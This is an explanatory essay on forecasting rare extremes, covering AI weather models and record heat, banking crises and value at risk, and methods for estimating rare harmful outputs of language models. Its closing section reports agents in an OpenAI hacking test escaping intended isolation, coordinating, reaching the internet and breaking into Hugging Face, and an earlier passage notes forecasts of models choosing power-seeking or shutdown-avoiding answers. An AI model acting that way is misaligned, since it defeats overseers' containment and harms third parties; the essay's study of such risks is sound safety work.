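The evidence of extrapolation is better for cold, where 203 observations fell more than two standard deviations beyond the old record. At two days ahead, all four AI models forecast these better than the physics-based ensemble. WeatherNext 2's average tail score was 0.38 °C, against 0.74 °C for the ensemble. For wind, the AI models' advantage shrank as observations went further beyond the record and as lead times grew. At two standard deviations and ten days, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 did about 5% worse than the ensemble, and only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead at every margin and lead time.

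### Disagreement about what the weather was

The rankings also depend on which dataset represents the actual weather. The studies use ERA5, which most AI models are trained on, and ECMWF's operational analysis, which estimates the weather at the moment a forecast begins and comes from the same system as ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

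Van Velthoven and colleagues re-evaluated the 2020 forecasts, changing only the dataset used to measure the errors. The table gives the typical error of forecasts made two days ahead on records identified in ERA5.

| Record | Model | Error against ERA5 | Error against the operational analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| Heat (°C) | GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Cold (°C) | HRES | 2.51 | 1.25 |
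| Cold (°C) | GraphCast | 2.00 | 1.69 |
| Wind (m/s) | HRES | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| Wind (m/s) | GraphCast | 1.59 | 1.51 |

For temperature, each model has the smaller error on the dataset closest to its own system. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues measured each model against its own dataset, as is usual, which here would give errors of 0.87 °C for HRES and 1.42 °C for GraphCast. They also tested versions of the AI models meant for operational use, measuring every model against the operational analysis. HRES again did best, but that analysis comes from its own system. For wind, HRES had the smaller error on either dataset, so that part of their finding is better supported.

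The replies have the same weakness. WeatherNext 2's developers adjusted it to the operational analysis after its main training, and Wessel and colleagues scored forecasts against that analysis for their main results. When they used ERA5 instead, the advantage of both AI ensembles became much less consistent, and for heat records three days ahead, both ensembles had worse Brier scores than the physics-based ensemble. When Van Velthoven and colleagues scored forecasts against the operational analysis instead of ERA5, the three AI models trained only on ERA5 mostly lost their lead at the old heat record, though most regained it at wider margins above the record.

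As a more independent check, Wessel and colleagues compared the three ensembles with readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. The AI ensembles missed 50% to 52% of station records entirely, with every member too low, while the physics-based ensemble missed 62% to 63%. The AI ensembles still did better, but by much less than in the headline figures. Some of the misses are probably due to weather stations being hotter than the average of the grid cell around them.

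Messori and colleagues' review, from November 2026, still gives physics-based models the advantage on record-breaking events. They searched the literature at the end of October and kept 73 peer-reviewed papers that compared AI and physics-based models on extreme weather. They found broad agreement that AI models are mostly better on temperature extremes and the paths of tropical cyclones, while the evidence on the intensity of events leans toward physics-based models. The evidence they cite on record-breaking events, which they call narrower, consists of one systematic global evaluation and several case studies, all favoring physics-based models.

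The review excludes preprints from its formal assessment, so it leaves out the October studies by Wessel, Van Velthoven and their colleagues. Its conclusion about records fairly reflects the peer-reviewed work but does not account for the replies. The case studies still matter because several concern the strength of winds and storms, where the replies offer the least support for AI. Wessel and colleagues studied only temperature, and say it is still unknown whether AI models can forecast cyclones or rainfall beyond the historical record.

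### Hurricanes

Tropical cyclones show the difference between predicting where an extreme event will occur and predicting how strong it will be. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) examines 178 cyclones, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025. For the 2025 storms, it tests FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2. FGN gave the actual positions a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms with enough usable forecasts. It was also better at locating the area of strongest wind.

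Its peak winds were nevertheless too weak at short and medium range, while those of the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the operational analysis. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that paths are easier to predict because the large-scale winds that steer a cyclone are not rare. Even the models trained without strong storms predicted paths well, so doing so is little evidence that a model can extrapolate. Chalumeau and colleagues also studied only storms that had formed, so they could not measure how often a model predicts a cyclone that never appears.

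### Whether the records were new to the models

A "record" tests extrapolation only if it exceeds anything in the model's training data. Some studies don't guarantee this, because they measure records against an earlier period than the one the models learned from.

| Study | Period that sets the records | Test year | Last year of training data | Beyond the local training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
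| Zhang and colleagues | 1979–2017 | 2018, 2020 | 2017, but 2019 for GraphCast in the 2020 test | Yes, except possibly for GraphCast in 2020 |
| Biegert and colleagues | 1979–2017 | 2022 | 2017 for Pangu-Weather, later for GraphCast and Aurora | Only for Pangu-Weather |
| Wessel and colleagues | 1979–2017 | 2022 | 2021 for WeatherNext 2 | Not always |
| Van Velthoven and colleagues | 1979–2021 | 2022 | 2018 to 2021, depending on the model | Yes, at the hours they compared |

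If a town reached 41 °C in 2019 and 40.5 °C in 2022, Wessel and colleagues could count the second value as a record even though WeatherNext 2 had been trained on the hotter day. Their results therefore show good forecasts of very unusual heat, but some of the "records" required no extrapolation. Zhang and colleagues' extra test with the operational GraphCast had a more serious overlap between training and test data, since the model's developers had adjusted it on data from 2016–2021, including the test year 2020. Both overlaps should help the AI models, so they weaken the case of Wessel and colleagues but not that of Zhang and colleagues, whose AI models did worse anyway.

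The comparison by Van Velthoven and colleagues is the cleanest, but its records are still local and specific to one calendar month. If a town's hottest March day on record reached 25 °C, a March day of 27 °C breaks the record, even if the town reaches 38 °C every July and other places often reach 27 °C in March. A model trained on data from the whole world and the whole year may have many similar examples to learn from. Only Sun and colleagues made sure that the training data contained no comparable storm anywhere in the tropics, and the AI model failed outright only in their experiment.

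These results are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. AI ensembles can give useful probabilities for temperatures beyond a local record, which is strong evidence that they are not generally limited to the highest value recorded locally. They may have succeeded by learning from analogous events, and none of the replies tests an event that has no analogue. Wessel and colleagues say that their findings do not rule out limits on extrapolation. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) still lists unprecedented extremes among the known failures of AI weather models.

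Hassanzadeh and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that accurate forecasts show a model has learned the laws of physics. They trained AI models to run the weather backward and found them skillful up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. A physics-based calculation run backward breaks down almost at once, because friction and mixing destroy information about earlier states. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to training data that leave out the smallest and fastest motions. An AI model learns the usual effect of those motions on larger weather systems without the errors that grow from them. This works well for ordinary weather but could fail if the usual effect changes in a storm of unfamiliar strength. However, Chalumeau and colleagues found that AI ensembles reproduced how wind and pressure vary together in cyclones, once they had allowed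 for the models' weaker winds. The models have evidently learned some physical relationships that hold in severe storms.

The clearest next step would be to repeat Sun and colleagues' experiment with a modern ensemble such as WeatherNext 2, removing all comparable events from the training data and scoring the probabilities the ensemble gives them. Each of the 25 FourCastNet models took about a week to train on four processors, and newer models take much more computation. Until someone runs this experiment, there is good reason to follow Zhang and colleagues' advice to keep running physics-based and AI models side by side. The AI models in their study all tended to miss the same records, so another AI model trained on the same data would be a poor substitute for a physics-based one.

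## Market crashes

Markets produce enormous numbers of prices every day, but nearly all of them come from ordinary trading. Naked Capitalism's *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (2025) argues that two things keep data on extreme financial events scarce. Unlike a storm forecast, a market forecast can change the event it predicts, because traders act on it. Banks and regulators also change how the system works after each crisis, so the next one strikes a different system.

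### How many crises there are to study

*Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) lists 164 banking crises worldwide between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases. An episode normally qualifies only if the banking system shows serious distress, such as bank runs or heavy losses, and the government responds with at least three of six measures, such as nationalizing large banks or guaranteeing their debts.

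The 164 crises provide less information than 164 independent events would, because they come in waves. Latin America had one in the early 1980s, the former Soviet countries in the 1990s and East Asia in 1997. Another 25 crises began in 2007–09, most of them as part of the same global collapse. Treating those 25 as independent would count that collapse many times.

Any one country has far fewer crises on record. The database lists two for the United States, one in 2007 and a borderline case in 1988. World Commerce Review's *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* cites an earlier edition of the database for the estimate that a typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has one systemic crisis in 43 years. The financial system can change greatly in that time. In 1964, 43 years before the 2007 crisis, most exchange rates were fixed and nobody traded mortgage-backed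 securities.

The number of recorded crises also depends on the threshold for counting one. In March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day, nearly a quarter of its deposits. Credit Suisse, which held 14.2% of Swiss banking assets, failed the same month. Laeven and Valencia count neither episode as a systemic crisis. Emergency lending in Switzerland reached 4.5% of the banking system's liabilities, just short of the 5% threshold for one of their six measures. Laeven and Valencia credit quick official action with keeping the trouble from spreading, so here too successful prevention reduced the number of crises in the data.

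### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks need to measure their risk every day, whether or not they have a crisis to learn from. According to *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (Haldane, 2009), the chairman of JP Morgan called in 1989 for a daily report on how much the bank could lose if the next day turned out fairly bad. The usual measure became value at risk, the smallest amount that losses have no more than a chosen probability of exceeding. If a portfolio's one-day value at risk at the 99% level is $1 million, it should lose more than $1 million on at most one day in 100.

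Value at risk doesn't measure how large the losses beyond it are. Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk, accounts for their size by averaging the losses on the worst 1% of days. The table compares two imaginary portfolios.

| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Days with no loss | 98% | 98% |
| Days with a loss of $1 million | 2% | 1.9% |
| Days with a loss of $50 million | None | 0.1% |
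| Value at risk, 99% | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected shortfall, 99% | $1 million | $5.9 million |

On the worst 1% of days, portfolio B loses $50 million a tenth of the time and $1 million the rest of the time, an average loss of $5.9 million. A trader who sells insurance against crashes could hold such a portfolio. The premiums add to profits on ordinary days, so traders have a reason to prefer B if their bank limits them only by value at risk.

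Expected shortfall shows the difference only if the data include a day with a $50 million loss, and a year of 250 trading days has about a 78% chance of containing no such day. Extreme value theory would be little help, because B's large loss can't be inferred from its ordinary ones.

### How calm data encourage borrowing

Haldane, then responsible for financial stability at the Bank of England, called October 1998 to June 2007 a "Golden Decade". Banks had vast amounts of data from those years, but the years were unusually calm. The long-run standard deviation of British economic growth was about four times as high as in that period. In the worst of the 25 years before 2007, the economy shrank by 1.4%, whereas a one-in-25-year fall averaged 3.8% over the whole historical record.

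Haldane calculated value at risk for several British banks from their share prices, first using data up to July 2007 and then including the crisis. Including the crisis raised value at risk by almost 60% on average and more than doubled it for some banks. He also priced insurance against a 50% fall in British shares. A seller who relied on data from the Golden Decade would have undercharged by nearly 90%.

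Low measured risk can also make the next crisis worse. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money and must keep its value at risk at or below $10 million. If value at risk is normally 2% of its holdings, it can hold $500 million of assets. After several calm years the figure falls to 1%, so the fund can borrow more and hold $1 billion. A 10% fall in prices would now wipe out all of its own money instead of half. If volatility then returns to normal, its value at risk doubles to $20 million, and the fund has to sell half its assets to meet the limit.

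A fund's sales matter more when many other funds estimate risk from the same calm years, because they will all buy in good times and all sell when volatility rises. Their sales push prices down and raise volatility further, which forces more sales. British banks' balance sheets grew more than threefold during the Golden Decade. Low measured risk was one cause, but Haldane also blames bankers' incentives and their expectation that governments would rescue them.

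### October 1987

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6%. *Stock Market Crash of 1987* (Bernhardt and Eckblad) describes this as still the largest one-day fall in the index's history. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) reports that the broader S&P 500 index fell about 20% and futures contracts on it fell 29%.

Much of the later debate concerned portfolio insurance, a strategy meant to protect investors from falling prices. Its providers used computer models to decide how much of a portfolio to keep in stocks, and sold stocks or futures as the market fell. This can work for one investor as long as others are willing to buy. But if many investors follow the same rule, each round of sales lowers prices and triggers the next.

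A simple calculation shows how suddenly the effect can grow. Suppose each 1% fall makes insurers sell enough to push prices down by another k%. An initial fall of 1% then becomes

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

percent. If k is 0.1, the total fall is about 1.1%. If k is 0.5 it is 2%, and if k is 0.9 it is 10%. The value of k rises with the amount of money that follows the strategy, so a k estimated when few investors used it would be far too low for a market in which many did.

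Carlson reports that portfolio insurers made roughly 40% of the futures sales that day, excluding sales by market makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell. Some other institutions had expected that the insurers would need to sell and tried to sell first. Officials disagreed about how much this selling mattered. The Securities and Exchange Commission described several ways in which portfolio insurance could have harmed the market. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange accepted that portfolio insurance had contributed to the crash but denied that it could explain the crash's size. The acting head of the futures regulator said that actual trades did not fit the theory of a downward spiral.

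The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's clearinghouse also demanded cash from its member firms to cover losses, in calls about ten times the average size, and the New York exchange reported some trades more than an hour late. The economist Robert Shiller surveyed investors soon afterward, and many said they had reacted more to the fall in prices than to any news. That suggests a feedback loop that didn't depend entirely on computers. With only one such day to examine, nobody can separate these causes with much confidence.

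A week before the crash, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported concerns that, in a falling market, portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks". Because people had described the danger before it appeared in the data, the crash was a gray swan rather than a novel event.

### August 2007 and the 25-standard-deviation days

Twenty years later, a group of "quant" hedge funds lost heavily while the rest of the market was fairly calm. These funds used computer models to buy some stocks and bet against others, so that market-wide movements would roughly cancel out. In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) simulated a simple strategy of this kind, which each day bought the previous day's losers and bet against its winners. It lost 6.85% from August 7 to 9, or 7.6 standard deviations based on the previous year's volatility, then gained 5.92%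 on August 10.

Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund sold its holdings in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages. Its sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Some of those funds then cut their own positions, which deepened the losses and made them miss part of the rebound. This explanation is tentative because funds keep their trades secret, but the quick recovery supports it, since prices would have had little reason to bounce back if the companies' prospects had changed. In a follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) found signs that market makers also withdrew money starting on August 8.

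The simulated strategy showed no stress in August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was collapsing, so a test against the last crisis would have found nothing wrong. But the strategy's success had since led many more funds to adopt similar ones, which helped make it dangerous. Its average simulated return fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, and Khandani and Lo infer that funds borrowed more to keep their profits up.

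Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates how rare such losses would be if daily results followed a normal distribution, or bell curve.

| Size of daily loss, in standard deviations | Expected once in about |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 years |
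| 4 | 126 years |
| 5 | 14,000 years |
| 7 | 3 billion years |
| 10 | 5 × 10^20 years |
| 25 | 1.3 × 10^135 years |

When a market loss is nearly impossible under a model, it is sensible to conclude that the model was wrong. Taleb makes this argument in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* about two partners of Long-Term Capital Management, who blamed its failure on a "10 sigma" event, or a move of ten standard deviations. The chance of a 10 sigma day is about 1 in 10^23 under the bell curve. Suppose it is one in a million under an alternative model, and someone starts out a billion times more confident in the bell curve. By Bayes' rule, a single such day should shift the odds to about 130 million to one against the bell curve.

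A distribution with fatter tails can make a 25-standard-deviation loss far more likely. Studies of stock returns often find a tail that follows a power law with an exponent of about 3, and under one standard distribution with that exponent, such a loss would occur about once in 300 years. Dowd and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that fatter tails would make no practical difference because even a probability 10^100 times higher would still be tiny. Several such losses in a row would still be an extraordinary coincidence if the days were independent. More probably, volatility had risen far above its level in the data Goldman used to calculate the standard deviation.

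### The crisis of 2008

The losses of August 2007 were small compared with those that followed. The table gives Laeven and Valencia's estimates for five countries. Lost output is the shortfall from the earlier trend over four years, as a share of one year's gross domestic product (GDP).

| Country | Lost output (% of GDP) | Direct cost to the government (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 | 4.5 |
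| United Kingdom | 25 | 8.8 |
| Germany | 12 | 2.7 |
| Iceland | 35 | 37.6 |
| Ireland | 108 | 37.6 |

The banking crisis did not cause all of this lost output, since other shocks hit the same economies. The trend may also be too high where it includes an unsustainable boom, as in Ireland.

Banks had relied on diversification, expecting gains on some assets to offset losses on others. Haldane shows that correlations between assets rose abruptly in the crisis. For ten equally risky assets with no correlation, the standard deviation of an equal mix is 32% of that of a single asset. At a correlation of 0.9 it is 95%, so the mix becomes about three times as risky without the bank buying or selling anything. Correlations between banks rose too. Haldane estimated that value at risk for the typical British bank was about 40% higher when other banks were under stress.

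### Early warnings from other countries

No country has had many crises, but researchers can pool data from several countries, much as hydrologists pool data from several rivers. In *Credit Booms Gone Bust* (2012), Schularick and Taylor examined 14 countries from 1870 to 2008 and found that rapid growth in lending was a powerful predictor of a crisis. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues added asset prices in *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), using data on crises around the world since the Second World War. When both credit and asset prices had grown rapidly for three years, the chance of a crisis within the next three years was about 40%, compared with about 7% in normal times.

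Six of every ten such warnings are therefore not followed by a crisis within three years, and even a correct warning doesn't show when the crisis will start. This makes the warnings poor guidance for a trader, but they are still useful to a regulator. If stricter rules during a boom reduced the chance of a crisis from 40% to 30%, and a crisis cost 30% of a year's GDP, the rules would save 3% of a year's GDP on average and would be worth having if they cost less than that.

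The warnings do not cover every kind of crisis. Laeven and Valencia's latest update added 13 episodes, most of which began with shocks outside the financial sector, such as the fall in oil prices from late 2014. A system based on credit booms could miss such crises. The 40% figure may also become too high. Since 2008, international rules have let regulators make banks build up extra capital in good times, and if this works, fewer booms will end in a crisis.

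### Shared AI systems

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* that AI will make crises faster and more severe. Each crisis differs in detail from earlier ones, so AI systems have little to learn from, and nobody knows how banks and governments will react to extreme stress. In a 2025 keynote speech, Danielsson called this "wrong way risk", because AI is least reliable on the decisions that matter most.

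Their other concern is that similar systems will act alike. They model this as a game of strategic complements, meaning that selling becomes more attractive to each firm as more of the others sell. Suppose a fund can sell an asset now for $95. If it waits, the asset will be worth $100 if other funds hold on but only $60 if they sell. Waiting is better only if the fund thinks the chance that the others will sell is below 12.5%. Funds with different data and methods will make different estimates, and some will wait. If all of them use similar AI systems trained on the same data, their estimates may all rise above 12.5% at once, and all of them may sell within seconds.

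The early-warning studies weaken the first part of this argument. Crises that differ in detail can still have common causes, and the World Commerce Review article itself attributes them all to a few well-understood drivers, including high borrowing. An AI system could therefore learn to recognize a fragile financial system without being able to predict what will set off a crisis. This is compatible with the view in Danielsson's 2026 lecture slides that the state of the system matters more than the size of the shock.

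The second part has better support, though not yet from an AI-driven crisis. In August 2007, similar strategies produced losses of the kind that Danielsson and Uthemann fear. In the simulated markets of *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), trading programs learned to keep profits above the competitive level without communicating or being told to cooperate, so separate programs can arrive at matching behavior on their own.

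In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), however, the economists Hansen and Lee found that language models herded less than people. They used a classic test of herd behavior, in which each trader has some private information and can see what others have done. The models relied more on their private information than people did, which might mean fewer bubbles. But they could be led to herd when instructed to maximize profit, which is the instruction a trading firm is most likely to give. The test also gave each model different information, whereas Danielsson and Uthemann worry about systems that have the same information.

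How fast officials respond will also matter. Danielsson and Uthemann find that the likelihood of a crisis depends directly on how effective the authorities are. The run on Silicon Valley Bank took about a day with nothing more advanced than online banking, and a run by automated systems could leave officials much less time.

### Simple rules and complex models

If crises are rare and the market keeps changing, a simple rule may work better than a detailed model. Spreading money optimally over 500 stocks requires estimating 124,750 correlations. Two years of trading provide about 250,000 daily returns, or two for each correlation, and older data may no longer apply. Dividing the money equally is almost certainly not optimal, but it requires no estimates, so estimation errors can't affect it.

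Haldane applied this reasoning to regulation in a 2012 speech, *The dog and the frisbee*. The title refers to a dog that can catch a frisbee by following a simple rule (Kwak, 2012). According to the Bank of England's summary, Haldane criticized international banking rules for their growing complexity and reliance on banks' own models. He favored simple measures such as the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets without adjusting for their risk.

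A later Bank of England paper, *Taking uncertainty seriously* (2014), found that simple methods of setting capital requirements can beat complex ones when data are limited or tails are fat. In the journal version, Aikman et al. report that simple indicators, such as leverage and the ratio of loans to deposits, often predicted which large banks would fail in the global financial crisis better than more complex measures. This evidence comes from a single crisis, however, and the best indicators for the next one may be different.

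*Epistemic Compression* (Lukas, 2026) reviews 15 fields and finds that simple models did better in eight of the ten where conditions were unstable, while complex models did better in all five stable ones. It also compares three kinds of model, trained on 75,088 consumer loans and tested on 668,651 later ones, by the chance that each would rate a loan that went bad as riskier than one that did not. From training to the later loans, this chance fell from 0.720 to about 0.681 for a neural network but rose by 0.020 for a simple formula with eight inputs.

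The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because Lukas chose the best model by how little its performance changed, not by how accurate it was on the later loans. A consistently mediocre model could therefore be chosen. He also chose the 15 fields to illustrate a range of conditions, and he describes the review as exploratory.

According to Kwak, supporters of simple financial rules say they are easier to monitor and harder to evade, while opponents say a complicated financial system needs complicated rules. One simple rule, the leverage ratio, shows why the opponents have a point. If a bank must hold $3 of capital for every $100 of assets, it needs the same capital for safe government bonds as for risky loans. Since the loans pay more, the rule gives it a reason to choose them. Rules that require more capital for riskier assets remove that incentive, but someone has to estimate the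 risks, often using data from calm years. The international rules introduced after 2008, known as Basel III, use both methods, with a leverage ratio as a backstop in case the risk estimates are too low.

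## AI behaviour that has not been seen before

Economists have 164 banking crises to compare, but the developers of a new AI model have no record of how it behaves in public use. They have to rely on tests, which can miss a known kind of harmful output, such as instructions for making a poison, if the model produces it too rarely. Tests can also miss failures that nobody thought to test for.

### The gap between testing and use

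A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one query in ten million. In 100,000 tests, its developers have a 99% chance of seeing no harmful answers, but in a billion uses they should expect 100. If the tests find none, the rule of three says only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000, so there could still be as many as 30,000 harmful answers in a billion uses.

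Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a test can miss when it takes only one answer per request. They put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. They first took one answer per request, with the model choosing the most likely token at every step. Then they randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request and used another program to judge whether each was harmful.

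| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second column of percentages depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to get a harmful answer even if none did. The figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge makes this mistake less often, at least on that model's answers. The models tested are also small, and the largest commercial ones may refuse more reliably.

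### Estimating what ordinary sampling misses

An output can be rare because few questions provoke it or because the model seldom gives it even when asked one of those questions. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) made an early attempt to measure the first kind of rarity, using three tiny models. They estimated how often random strings of a given type, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code, would make a model choose a particular next token. The models always chose the most likely token, so all the randomness came from the input.

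Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find each token's true probability, then selected tokens that occurred between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. They gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs. If a token has a probability of one in ten million, 65,536 ordinary samples would contain 0.007 examples of it on average.

Importance sampling draws rare cases on purpose and reweights them. If P(x) is the normal probability of input x, and Q(x) is its probability under a distribution that favors the rare output, the estimate from k draws is

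(1/k) × sum of h(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

Here the draws come from Q, and h(x) is 1 if the rare output occurs and 0 if it does not. Suppose 500 of 1,000 draws produce the output, and each of those 500 inputs is 50,000 times less likely under P than under Q. The 500 successes then count as 500/50,000, or 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives a probability of 1 in 100,000.

Activation extrapolation requires no examples of the output. Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. Suppose a token appears only when two of them are unusually high at once, and each is high for one input in 1,000. In 65,536 inputs, each will be high about 66 times, but the two may never be high together. If they are independent, the chance that both are high is one in a million. Wu and Hilton's best method of this type split each set of activations into two parts and combined parts from different inputs,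 so 65,536 runs could yield up to 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The method's weakness is that it assumes the two parts are independent.

Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation is worth developing, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that produces the output. Their example is a program that scrambles its input into a code. Finding an input that yields a given code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Extrapolation might also help developers train a model against a failure they have no example of, by adjusting the model until the estimated probability falls. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad cases and training on them, which developers already do.

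A third method, multilevel splitting, divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event, for example, can be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies this method to the activations of small models. It starts with many sets of activations, discards those furthest from producing the target token, and copies and slightly varies the rest. It then raises the threshold for keeping a set and repeats the process. Multiplying the fractions that pass each threshold gives an estimate of the event's probability. The variations follow a distribution fitted to the activations, so the estimate can be wrong if the fit is poor in the tail.

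How the methods rank depends on which mistakes the score penalizes. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton used the score

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

where lower is better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores only 1.4. Parulekar and Liu found that splitting beat the recombination method in two of three models, and nearly tied in the third, when the score treated the two mistakes about equally. With a heavy penalty for low estimates, recombination could win because it tended to guess too high. For a catastrophic failure, guessing too high is probably the safer mistake, but a developer who overestimates every risk won't know which one to fix first.

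Those tests all concerned a single token, whereas Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of whole harmful answers. They compared a model's activations on safe and unsafe examples and added the difference to its activations as it wrote, which made harmful answers more common. They then sampled answers from this altered model and reweighted them. The estimates generally matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

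The method's smallest estimates are harder to trust because 10,000 direct samples can't confirm a probability of one in a billion. The method can also miss harmful answers that the original model sometimes gives but the altered model almost never gives. It requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

Even a precise estimate of the risk from one request can be a poor guide to the risk from the same request in other words. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model. For one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion. For the riskiest of its 25 rewordings, it was 1.5 in 1,000.

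### Forecasting from a small test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme value theory to predict how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set than the one tested. Each query has its own probability of producing a given harmful output. Even if no test query produces it, some have higher probabilities than others, and the highest ones can be used to estimate how the maximum grows as more queries are added.

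Jones and colleagues found that −ln p(n) roughly follows a power law in n, where p(n) is the level that one query in n exceeds. They fitted the law to the ten riskiest test queries and extended it. In the illustration below, −ln p(n) halves with each tenfold increase in n. The first two rows represent measurements and the others represent forecasts.

| Number of queries | −ln p(n) | Chance that the riskiest query produces the output |
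|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 37% |

Someone who sent the riskiest of 100,000 queries ten times would have about a 77% chance of getting the harmful output, even though a test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly not have produced it.

A few hundred sampled answers are too few to measure a chance of 1 in 9 million. Jones and colleagues instead chose one harmful sentence for each of 19 dangerous substances and calculated its probability by multiplying the model's probabilities for each token. This is quick, but it leaves out every answer that gives the same information in other words.

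They generated 100,000 queries per substance and used samples of 100 to 1,000 to try to predict how risky the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they predicted the worst of 90,000 queries from 900. The average error across all settings was about fiftyfold, so some errors must have been far larger. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries instead of the riskiest ten.

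In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled actual answers and counted an answer as a success if it contained a key piece of information. Their predictions of whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of attempts were correct 75% of the time. They also forecast how often a model given a role, such as health assistant, would choose answers that meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. These forecasts were fairly accurate, but the questions were multiple choice, and the answers a model chooses may differ from what it does when it can act.

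The longest forecasts covered about a thousandfold increase in queries. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses is a millionfold increase, and nobody has checked whether the power law holds that far.

### Two things the tester must already know

The tester has to define the behaviour before estimating its probability. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) make this the first stage of their procedure in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. They used a standard readability formula to measure how often a small model trained on children's stories wrote something very hard to read. Such a formula can identify an extremely rare difficult story, but it would rate a cruel story written in short words as easy to read.

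A broad definition of misbehaviour can cover many actions that nobody has listed. For example, a developer could ask another model to judge whether an agent did anything its instructions did not allow. But the judge must be able to recognize a violation, and Angell and colleagues warn that a capable enough system could do harm that the judge fails to detect.

The test queries must also resemble real ones. Jones and colleagues assume both come from the same distribution, but acknowledge that users will find new applications and attackers will adapt. Angell and colleagues report accurate predictions of the worst risk on "unseen" requests, but they split their 7,725 rewordings at random. Nearly every unseen request was therefore a rewording of one in the test set, and such requests are much easier to predict than requests on a new subject.

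A tester who lacks real queries can invent a distribution of them, but the test then no longer measures the risk in use. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). They estimated the probability of extremely long outputs with as few as 200 queries, using a form of multilevel splitting that requires only a model's answers. They generated the prompts by applying a mathematical procedure to a different model's vocabulary, and the probabilities changed substantially when they changed the model that supplied the vocabulary. They say the results are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in practice.

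### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models as agents that could run commands and use other programs. The agents were given 898 hacking exercises, each of which required exploiting a software flaw to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and it intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. But many of the agents found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

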